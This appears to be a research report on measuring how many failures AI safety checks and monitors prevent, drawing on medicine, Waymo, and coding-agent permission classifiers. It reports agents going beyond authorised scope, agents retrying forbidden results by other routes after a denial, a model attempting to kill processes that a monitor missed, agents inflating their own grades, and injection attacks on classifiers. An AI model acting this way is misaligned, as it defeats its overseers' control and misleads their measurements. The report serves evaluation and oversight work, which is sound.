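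Some of the correlation between the strong judges may come from mistakes in the labels. Each of the three chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. On a mislabelled pair, all the good judges would appear to be wrong together. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues report that random label errors barely changed the figure for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would have little effect on it.

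Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used firmer labels, based on judgments from 100 people per item. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven companies were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time.

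### Graders for an agent's memory

The most direct test of a second grader comes from agents that learn from their past work by storing each answer with a score and looking up similar cases when a new task arrives. In real use there is usually no answer key, so the agent scores itself. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers to factual questions as right, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini. The agent may then treat those mistakes as good examples.

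Asadolahi and colleagues tried to repair Haiku's scores with other graders. For each grader, they measured how closely its errors followed the errors in Haiku's scores and how closely its verdicts followed the truth.

| Second grader | Correlation with the self-grading errors | Correlation with the truth |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Same model, answering again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Same model, as a hostile judge | 0.36 | 0.22 |
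| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Grader that looks up evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.4 comes from a different company than Haiku, but it repeated Haiku's errors almost as much as Haiku itself did when acting as a hostile judge. Adding more judges didn't help. When all three GPT models agreed on a verdict, they were right only 21% of the time. The smallest GPT model mostly avoided Haiku's errors, but only because its verdicts were unrelated to the truth.

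Only the grader that looked up evidence did well on both measures. In a set of 300 stored answers, Haiku had marked 144 as right, but only 15 of them were. (That is a worse record than the 31% above implies, so the two figures must come from different sets of answers.) The evidence-based grader led the system to mark down 123 of the 144, and all 123 answers were in fact wrong. Marking down no right answers was partly luck, since there were only 15, but 123 answers chosen at random would have included about 13 of them.

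Asadolahi and colleagues also worked out how much a second score can improve the first. Let β be the share of the first grader's error that the second repeats, and let v be the variance of the second grader's unrelated errors, divided by the variance of the first grader's errors. The best mixture of the two scores removes this share of the original error variance:

- share removed = (1 − β)² ÷ ((1 − β)² + v)

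If v is 1, the mixture removes half of the variance when β is 0, a fifth when β is 0.5, and none when β is 1. A second grader that repeats all of the first one's mistakes is useless for this purpose.

Language models look more promising as second graders in Richardson's database query experiment. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each query was correct, and their scores had a correlation of 0.43. Richardson takes this as a sign that they make different errors, but the correlation alone doesn't show that, because two good judges should often agree by both being right. The improvement from combining them is better evidence. Given one right and one wrong query, GPT-4o alone scored the right one higher 77% of the time, and the two judges together did so 82% of the time. So a judge from another company can help, though much less than the looked-up evidence did in the memory experiment.

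### What a second grader has to show

Asadolahi and colleagues require a second grader's verdicts to track the truth and its errors to be unrelated to those of the first grader. A team can test both conditions on a small set of examples with trusted labels before relying on the grader. The two conditions can conflict. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

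The surest way to keep the held-out grader's errors unrelated to those of the correcting check is to use a different kind of evidence. If a language model guides the agent, the grader could run the code, look up the claim or ask a person. Pinterest, for instance, has people check part of its separate labelling model's work. If the check is a classifier that blocks attacks, a team can set some attacks aside while building the classifier and use them only for the final test.

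The memory experiment also shows that a check can improve an agent's results and still be a poor measure of how often the agent fails. In a second test, an agent wrote database queries, and the system marked down stored queries that crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the queries it marked down were wrong, and accuracy on new questions rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. These warning signs missed most wrong queries. That did little harm to the agent's results, because the missed queries kept their old scores, but a failure rate based on the signs would have been far too low. The accuracy figures came from the benchmark's own answers, which the agent never saw.

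For products without an answer key, the trusted examples have to include failures that got past the first check, because the second grader will have to find failures like these. Collecting them takes a lot of work. In the 10,000-output example, reviewers had to read 500 passed outputs to find five.

The second grader can reduce how much reviewers have to read, while they still decide which outputs are failures. Suppose it flags 150 of the 9,505 passed outputs. Reviewers read all 150 and find 60 failures, then read 1,000 of the other 9,355 at random and find four. Scaling those four up to all 9,355 gives about 37 failures, for a total of roughly 97, with a wide margin of error. The second grader's sensitivity on these failures is then about 62%, even if it scored 80% on a benchmark. If it had missed more of the failures that the first check missed, reviewers would have found fewer failures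 among the flagged outputs and more in the random sample, and the estimate would have been less precise but still unbiased.

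## Whether uncorrected outcomes can be estimated without letting failures through

If a system blocks a payment or stops an agent halfway through a job, the uncorrected result never exists, so a held-out grader can't score it. Stripe let some payments it would have blocked go through at random to see their outcomes, and some researchers doubt that anything short of such an experiment can work. Others think that a team can infer the missing outcomes from cases that happened to go uncorrected, simulate them, or test the check with planted failures.

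Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) give reasons for doubt in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*. They studied hospital alarms and concluded that evaluations without experimental data either measure nothing useful, rest on strong assumptions or show only the best case. For example, counting the correct warnings a model would have given in old records shows the most cases an alarm could prevent, but the alarm may prevent far fewer. Repeated alarms are harder to evaluate, because once staff respond to the first one, the old records no longer show what happens to the patient next. With ten chances to raise an alarm, there are 1,024 possible sequences of alarms, and each could end differently. A check that reviews an agent's commands one by one creates the same difficulty.

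### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Statisticians have written about this problem in medicine, where it is called verification bias, since at least 1983. It arises when a test result affects who gets the biopsy that would show whether the test was right. Models that predict illness add a complication, because doctors act on the prediction and may prevent the illness.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital system that warns of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, the record shows a warning and no septic shock, just as it would after a false alarm. Researchers now call such treatments *interfering medical interventions*.

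Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients would develop septic shock if nobody intervened. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 400 of the 500. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents three quarters of the cases.

| | If nobody were treated | As recorded |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Cases among flagged patients | 400 | 100 |
| Cases among other patients | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 40% | 10% |
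| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |

A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) added simulated treatments to the records behind a published hospital model. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who had the bad outcome than to one who didn't, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. This figure fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model never changed.

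Recorded accuracy can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, although they would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so its accuracy looks as good as before or better.

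### Looking only at the untreated

Excluding treated patients leaves only outcomes that nobody altered, but it also leaves a skewed sample. The untreated patients are mostly people the model rated as low risk, and which patients go untreated changes as doctors come to trust the model.

In the example, suppose doctors at first treat half of the flagged patients, chosen at random, and none of the others. The untreated patients then include 500 flagged ones, with 200 cases, and 9,000 others, with 100 cases. Sensitivity appears to be 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. A year later the doctors treat 80% of flagged patients, which leaves 200 flagged patients untreated, with 80 cases. Sensitivity now appears to be 80 ÷ 180, or 44%, although the true figure was 80% both times.

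Precision stays at 40% throughout because it concerns only flagged patients, and the doctors chose at random which of them to treat. Feng and colleagues build on this by monitoring how often the outcome occurs at a given level of predicted risk, instead of the model's overall error rate. They show that monitoring only untreated patients can then be enough if either of two conditions holds.

The first is *conditional exchangeability*. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the ones doctors treat and the ones they don't must have the same chance of the outcome if left untreated. This fails if doctors notice something that isn't in the model's data, such as a patient's grey complexion. The comparison can account for what the doctors noticed if the hospital records it.

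The second is *time-constant selection bias*, which allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as the resulting distortion stays the same over time. Suppose that patients with a given score have a 40% risk, but doctors treat the sickest, so the untreated ones have a 30% risk. If the untreated patients' risk later rises to 40% and the gap is still ten points, the risk for everyone with that score has risen to 50%. The hospital can therefore measure the increase correctly from untreated patients, even though their risk is lower than that of the whole group.

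If the hospital keeps updating the model, Feng and colleagues also require it to use separate patients for updating and for monitoring.

### Adding up small surprises

Their procedure is a version of the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from the 1950s for noticing when a process has changed.

1. Collect outcomes from an initial group of untreated patients and estimate how often the outcome occurs at each level of predicted risk.
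2. For each later untreated patient, take the difference between what happened and what the earlier patients' outcomes would lead one to expect.
3. Add up these differences from every possible starting date and keep the largest total, since nobody knows when the model may have started to go wrong.
4. Simulate many sequences in which nothing changes, and set a limit that only a chosen share of them, such as 10%, ever crosses.
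5. Raise an alarm when the real total crosses the limit.

In its simplest form, with y as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and p as the expected risk, the total after t patients is:

- largest total = maximum over all starting points k of |sum of (y − p) from patient k to patient t|

If the expected risk is 10% and the true risk rises to 15%, the total grows by about one for every 20 patients. After 400 patients it is around 20, while chance alone would typically move it by about six.

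In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10%, the procedure's actual rate was above the target when the initial group was small and approached it as the group grew. Continually retraining the model delayed alarms. After a large change in patients' risk, the median alarm came 80 patients later than with a fixed model. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm at all, because the model had often corrected itself first.

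Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who trusted the model enough to treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model failed mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. The procedure also became less reliable when changes in doctors' habits broke the second condition. In the worst case, the habits changed just as the model began to fail, and the chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%.

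Feng and colleagues also tested the procedure on a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia, using past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. The procedure raised an alarm in late 2020, and its results suggested that the change had begun that May. A real change is plausible, because the pandemic had altered who was having surgery and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm alone is modest evidence, because the limit allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and the analysis assumed that the first condition held.

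For AI systems, the result about trust matters most. Doctors sometimes overrule a warning, which leaves a few high-risk patients untreated. An automatic filter that blocks everything above a threshold leaves no high-risk cases uncorrected. The procedure can still track outputs below the threshold, but it can't assess the ones the filter blocked. Even for hospitals, Feng and colleagues suggest passive monitoring may not be enough if the likely problems are among patients who almost always get treated. One remedy they mention is withholding the model's advice from randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

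### Does randomising help?

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared ordinary records with data from randomised treatment. In their simulated hospital, a model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a doctor decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. They tried three standards: the model's average precision and its equivalent for negative predictions, the same figures within subgroups, and whether the model's predictions were too confident for any subgroup. They applied each standard to both sources of data, which made six procedures.

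Randomising sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without one. Doctors in the simulation normally left most patients without a follow-up, so randomising shrank that group and left less data for detecting a problem there. The choice of standard often mattered more than randomising. Among the procedures that adjusted for treatment, checking for overconfidence consistently detected changes best, and it worked about equally well with either source of data.

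That counts against the view that only experiments can work. But the procedures that used ordinary records had to assume conditional exchangeability, which a hospital can't verify from those records, and Feng and colleagues left violations of their assumptions to be studied in later simulations. Two of these procedures also require every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment. This requirement is less likely to hold when a model is more accurate, because doctors are then more likely to follow it every time.

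### Putting the prevented cases back

CUSUM shows that something has changed but not what the model's precision or sensitivity is now. Ansari and colleagues try to recover both by estimating how many cases the model's warnings prevented:

- prevented cases = cases prevented by treatment with the model in use − cases that treatment would have prevented anyway
- precision = (recorded cases among flagged patients + prevented cases) ÷ flagged patients
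- sensitivity = 1 − cases among unflagged patients ÷ (all recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the septic shock example, doctors treated 1,000 patients because of the model, and treatment cut their average risk by 30 percentage points, so it prevented 300 cases. Adding these cases back gives the correct precision, (100 + 300) ÷ 1,000, or 40%, and the correct sensitivity, 1 − 100 ÷ (200 + 300), or 80%.

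These estimates depend on the hospital's belief that treatment cuts the risk by 30 percentage points. If it believed the reduction was 20 points, it would calculate a precision of 30% and a sensitivity of 75%. If it believed the reduction was 40 points, it would calculate 50% and 83%.

If the treatment effect is misjudged by the same amount before and after the model is introduced, the error in precision equals the error in the treatment effect times the number of extra treatments, divided by the number of flags. The method is therefore more reliable where treatment is scarce. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model changes who gets a bed but not how many people do, so the error is close to zero.

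In simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. However, the settings that Ansari and colleagues list for all four scenarios give no weight to information that only the doctor has. The simulations therefore did not test the main danger, which is that a doctor treats a patient because of something missing from the record. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of such hidden influences cannot be tested. The method also covers only models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient and affect treatment only through their alerts, which rules out most agents.

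### Training a new model on corrected data

The missing outcomes also affect the next model. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to flu vaccination. If widespread vaccination makes flu rare, a model trained on the new data may indicate that people no longer need the vaccine.

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an emergency admission, and doctors intervene whenever the predicted risk is above 20%, which cuts the real risk to 10%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors intervene. A second model, trained on the results, predicts 10%, so they stop. A third then predicts 40% again. Liley and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, repeated updating leads to predictions that keep alternating between two values like this. Under other conditions the predictions converge, but on the risk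 after everyone has reacted to the prediction. In neither case do doctors learn what would happen if they did nothing.

One proposed remedy is to keep a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. This is equivalent to random release, and those patients lose whatever benefit the score brings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that because such groups are difficult to set up, other researchers have worked with data that the model has already influenced.

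### Replaying recorded failures

Unlike a medical patient, a software agent can be put back in the same situation and run again. OpenAI did this after a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions during internal use. The company paused access and added safeguards, including a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity and then restored limited access.

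The post gives no counts, so it is unclear how many "considerably more" is. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. It did no harm, but it seems more serious than that as evidence of what the model attempts and the monitor misses.

The choice of cases limits the result further. OpenAI picked environments where it already knew the model had failed, and it had used what it learned from those failures to build the safeguards. The test could therefore show that the safeguards work on similar problems, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use or how well the monitor catches failures that nobody had noticed.

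OpenAI also points out that a replay may not produce the same misbehaviour, because the model's choices are partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. This can make a new safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose a team selects 20 tasks on which an agent misbehaved once, and the agent misbehaves in 30% of its runs on each. If the team replayed all 20 once with no safeguards, it would see only about six failures. To measure an improvement, the team would have to replay each task several times with both the old and the new safeguards. To estimate a raw failure rate, it would have to choose tasks at random, including ones that had gone well.

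### What the car would have done

Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, has used simulation to estimate failures that a correction prevented. During testing, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. The company then wants to know whether the car would have crashed if the driver had not taken over.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes how Waymo estimates what its car would have done if the human driver had not taken over. Waymo gives its driving software the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the takeover and simulates the next few seconds. If the car's simulated path overlaps with another road user's recorded path, Waymo simulates that person too, using a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Without this step, a car that slowed down in the simulation might seem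 to be hit from behind by a driver who would have slowed as well.

In just over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all of them in 2019, the cars had 20 real contacts with other vehicles or people, including very minor ones. The simulations added 27 more. (Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the driver, so Waymo classes them as simulated and reports 18 real and 29 simulated.) The rate was about 3.3 contacts per million miles with the driver's help and 7.7 without it. The eight most severe events did or would have set off an airbag. Five of those eight were simulated, so a log of real contacts would have missed them.

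Waymo ran the simulations with the software that was on the car at the time. Newer software had benefited from the lessons of those takeovers, so testing it on the same takeovers could have been misleading. OpenAI's replay has this weakness, but OpenAI was using it to test new safeguards, not to estimate how often the old system would have failed.

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so the 27 simulated contacts imply at least 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of these, it missed at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. Schwall and colleagues accept that the simulation can err in either direction, because the other driver might have swerved in time or been distracted at the critical moment. Their model of human behaviour gives only one response to each situation, so the published count doesn't show this range of outcomes.

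*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) objects that proving a simulator accurate is as hard as proving the car safe. A simulator might predict the crash rate of one software version perfectly, but the next version might, once in 100 million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't include. This objection is strong for rare disasters and new software, but weaker for Waymo's count of mostly minor contacts, because Waymo used the original software and simulated only a few seconds from a real starting point.

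Waymo has also checked its simulator by comparing simulated results with test-track results for the same software before each start of fully autonomous operations, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving can provide enough information by itself to decide that a system is ready.

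Agents are partly easier to replay than cars because a team can exactly copy a computer's files, but not the pedestrians around a car. However, an agent's job may go on for hours after the blocked command, which makes replay harder because small differences have time to grow.

### Planting failures

A third approach tests the check instead of reconstructing what it prevented. A team mixes known failures into the normal flow and counts how many the check flags. If the check flags 80 of 100 planted failures, its sensitivity is 80%. Because the team knows which cases it planted, it can remove the other 20 before they reach users.

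The raw failure rate then follows from the number of real failures that the check caught:

- estimated failures = real failures caught ÷ sensitivity on planted failures

In the 10,000-output example, the check caught 400 real failures. Dividing 400 by 0.8, the share of failures the check catches, gives the correct total of 500. If nobody can tell which flags were right, as with blocked payments, the team can also plant acceptable cases to measure the false positive rate, and then use the Rogan–Gladen formula.

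All of this assumes that planted and natural failures are equally hard to catch. The next table shows what happens if they aren't. In every case, there are 500 natural failures and the check catches 80% of the planted ones.

| Real failures the check catches | Estimated total | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 400 (80%) | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 (60%) | 375 | 75 | 200 |
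| 200 (40%) | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| 100 (20%) | 125 | 25 | 400 |

As the check gets worse at catching real failures, the estimate of what it misses goes down, so a team watching that number would think its product was getting safer.

Planted failures are probably too easy to detect, because people who invent a bad case usually make it clearly bad. In Karne's tests of safety monitors, Llama Guard 3 flagged 78% of the directly worded harmful requests, but only about 25 of the 71 (35%) that the model under test answered. A team that used all the requests as planted failures would have measured a 78% detection rate. Dividing the 25 flagged requests by that rate would have given an estimate of about 32 dangerous requests instead of 71.

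The estimate can also be too high. If experts plant attacks much harder than anything real users try, and the check catches only half of them, the 400 real failures it caught would give an estimated total of 800.

The best planted cases are copies of natural failures, especially ones that the check missed but a user's complaint or a random review later revealed. Even these leave out failures that nobody has discovered.

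### Testing the estimate

Each of these methods makes a prediction that a few uncorrected outcomes can test. Suppose a payment company calculates with Ansari and colleagues' approach that 80% of its blocks are correct. If it releases 250 blocked payments at random, it can measure the same figure to within about five percentage points. If the measured figure is 60%, the company should drop the calculation. If the measured and calculated figures agree, it can rely on the calculation for a while and repeat the release after a major change. This lets through far less fraud than releasing payments all the time.

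A team can test a replay by checking whether it reproduces the endings of tasks that nobody interrupted. In 2020, Waymo had a little evidence of this kind, from 65,000 miles with no human driver. At the estimated rate of 7.7 contacts per million miles, about half a contact would be expected over that distance. There was one, which fits the estimate but would also fit a rate several times as high. A team can test planted failures by comparing the check's sensitivity to them with its sensitivity to failures that reviewers find in random samples of flagged and passed outputs.

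Where a check has no exceptions and the record can't show whether a blocked case was a failure, the sceptics are mostly right that uncorrected outcomes can't be estimated without letting some failures through. The methods from medicine depend on patients whom doctors happened not to treat, or on knowing the effect of treatment from another source. Without either, a team needs to let some cases through at random or use a replay that it has tested against real outcomes.

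Random release can fail too, if the difference it has to detect is small. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study experiments that assign predictions at random to see whether the predictions change what happens. For outcome rates a and b in the two groups, they estimate the minimum size of each group as:

- cases per group = 3.84 × (2(a + b) − (a + b)²) ÷ (2(a − b)²)

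An experiment needs about 190 cases per group to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 40%, and about 3,300 to distinguish 5% from 4%. Even with 3,300, it would miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it would take roughly 6,700 per group. If the failures are too harmful to release on that scale, a team may have to settle for a range calculated from planted failures of varying difficulty.

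## How blocking changes what coding agents do next

A coding agent keeps working after a block, whereas the record of a payment usually ends when Stripe blocks it. The log of one long coding session can therefore contain many denials. Their total doesn't measure the model's failures alone, because after the first denial the agent's input includes the block and usually the reason for it, so what the agent does next is partly a result of the check.

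### From a proposed action to a stopped run

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve risky actions one at a time, but Anthropic found that users approved 97% of these requests, many of them probably without reading. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier. Claude can search and read files, and edit files inside the project, without a classifier check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through these steps:

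1. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a branch of the code.
2. A fast first stage of the classifier decides whether the action might be dangerous. If so, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.
3. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives a denial with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block.
4. The agent tries something else or asks the user.
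5. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, it ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain an attacker's instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

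OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits the files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second agent reviews Codex's requests to go outside those limits. The reviewer can look at tool outputs and occasionally run its own read-only checks. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex gets the reason and has to choose a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Auto-review interrupts the work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

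### One intention, several denials

An agent may attempt the same forbidden action repeatedly. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured this with customer-service agents in simulated shops, airlines and phone companies. A rule-based check examined every tool call. When the check blocked a call, the agent learned only that the call hadn't run in one version, while in the other it also received the broken rule and a hint. Five Qwen models tried the same tasks under both versions.

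| | Denial only | Denial with the reason |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out properly | 34 | 48 |

Giving the reason cut blocked calls by 27%, although the models and the rules hadn't changed. For the largest model, the number of different blocked actions barely moved, from 59 to 58, while blocked calls fell from 107 to 73. Anyone who tracked only blocked calls would have concluded that this model misbehaved a third less. (Each model tried each task once per version, so chance explains some of the differences.)

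The number of blocked calls was also a poor measure of the harm the check prevented. Without the check, the same models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, compared with 983 blocked calls under the bare denial. Many of the blocked calls would have done nothing anyway, including hundreds of attempts by phone-company agents to use tools that only the customer had.

Counting different actions instead of calls removes exact repeats, but an agent can pursue one aim with several different commands, and somebody has to read the session to see that they belong together. The log may also mix different kinds of refusal, and only some of them are evidence about the model's behaviour. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists spending limits, the current mode, fixed rules, safety checks and a person's decision among the reasons a tool call may not run.

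It helps to record separately what the agent proposed, what the check decided and what took effect. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) did this in tests of how agents recover from errors. In six cases, agents repeated a request, such as sending an invoice, after learning that the original was still pending. The runtime denied five of the repeats and recognised the sixth as a duplicate, so a log of denials alone would have omitted one of the six attempts.

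### What the agent learns from a denial

A denial with a reason gives the agent information about what it may do, which can change its behaviour a great deal. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks each, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were often unclear about whose jobs or files the agent could touch. In 91 of the 384 runs, the agent changed something outside the permitted scope. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating that scope, no agent even proposed such a change.

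Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect. Claude Code did more than the user had authorised in 17.1% of runs when the request left the limits unstated, and in none when the request spelled them out. The reason given for a denial usually covers fewer limits than a request that spells them out, and the agent receives it partway through the task. But the agent still knows more about its limits afterwards, so its later actions don't reliably show what it would do on a new task.

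Some agents also respond to a refusal by trying to get the same result another way. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that models differ in how often they do this. If the check catches the new attempt, the log gains another denial. If the check misses it, the log shows only the first denial, just as it would if the agent had accepted the limit.

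A denial can be right even when the model has done nothing wrong. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The tool also overwrote part of the source code, which was not apparent from the request or the command. Auto mode allowed the command. An experimental approver, which first tried commands in a sandbox, blocked it and explained why. The agent then safely copied the files itself. The block prevented damage, but counting it as a model failure would blame the agent for following a clear instruction.

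### Stopping rules hide the worst runs

Suppose a team logs 1,000 sessions. In 990 of them, the agent receives 200 denials in total. In each of the other ten, it fixates on a forbidden result and would try to get it 90 times if nothing stopped it.

| | No stopping rule | Stop after three in a row |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Denials in the 990 ordinary sessions | 200 | 200 |
| Denials in the ten bad sessions | 900 | 30 |
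| Bad sessions' share of all denials | 82% | 13% |

The stopping rule is good for safety, but it makes the worst sessions look almost ordinary. A session stopped after three denials might have had more if it had continued, so three is only a minimum. Statisticians call such records *censored*. A log should mark which sessions the rule ended, so that nobody averages them with sessions that finished on their own.

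Denial counts from products with different stopping rules aren't comparable. Claude Code and Codex both stop an agent after three denials in a row. If harmless actions come between the denials, the agent can reach 20 in Claude Code, while Codex stops it at ten denials within 50 reviews. Lowering Claude Code's limit from 20 to ten would reduce the number of denials even if the agent stayed the same.

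Some benchmarks have stopping rules too. In *OSGuard* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, the agent can propose up to three actions at a given point. If the guardrail rejects all three, the run ends as a failure and the benchmark records the final block. Counting only final blocks would count those three rejections as one.

In an interactive Claude Code session, work can continue after the limit, but the user now approves the actions. Anthropic's evidence, discussed below, suggests that people catch far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier does. The most troublesome sessions may therefore continue under a weaker check, and a dangerous command the user approves won't appear among the classifier's denials. A user who has just seen three blocks in a row is probably more alert than usual, which would reduce this risk.

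### Counting up to the first denial

Retries, reasons and stopping rules all take effect after a denial. A team can avoid all three by counting only up to the first denial in each session:

- failure rate per action = confirmed failures at a first denial ÷ all actions up to and including the first denial

A session without denials contributes all its actions to the denominator. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 40,000 counted actions and 80 first denials, and reviewers confirm that 60 of the 80 were real failures. The rate is 60 ÷ 40,000, or 0.15%. This rate leaves out failures that the check missed, so the team also needs to read a random sample of the actions the check allowed.

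This rate is a poor measure of behavior late in long sessions, because it counts only sessions with no earlier denial, and those are probably the better behaved ones. Whether an agent persists after a denial is best reported separately, as the share of first denials after which the agent sought the same result again.

In a test environment, a team can turn the check off, as Qu and colleagues did for about 7,500 runs with four agent products. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went beyond its authorisation in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product around it. The lowest rates came from a product that asks the user before continuing. Even without a permission check, the raw failure rate depends on both the model and the surrounding software.

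### Anthropic's first figures for auto mode

Anthropic published two main figures when it introduced auto mode. One is that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 40, in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. A sample that size puts the rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.5%. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the calls were harmless. If it assumed they all were, some of the 40 may have been correct blocks. Employees of an AI company may also use the tool differently from other programmers.

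The second figure, 17%, is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed. It comes from 52 real cases in which Claude was *overeager*, meaning it took initiative beyond what the user would have approved. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases include only actions that somebody noticed, because an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its miss rate on all overeager actions is higher than 17%. For example, if unnoticed actions were as common as noticed ones and the classifier missed half of the unnoticed ones, its overall miss rate would be about 34%.

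Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose what information to give the classifier. Some of those choices may fit these actions especially well, so the 17% miss rate may be somewhat lower than it would be on new ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

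Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7% of them. This figure is much more precise but covers a narrower problem.

### The follow-up studies

Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic reported four more studies, two of which it carried out with outside firms.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| One planted dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | Sensitivity of people and of the classifier | People 13.6%, classifier 89% |
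| 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions | Attacks that succeed against the whole system | 0.09% without auto mode, none with it |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Share of attacks the classifier misses | 12% before changes, 7% after |
| Real sessions already flagged for review | Flagged sessions with serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested | Manual approval 6.3%, auto mode 2.4% |

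Paid professional testers worked on a coding task, and at one point the experimenters replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

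The study is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands without thinking, although the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The 89% depends on which commands the experimenters chose, as with any test that uses planted failures. The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

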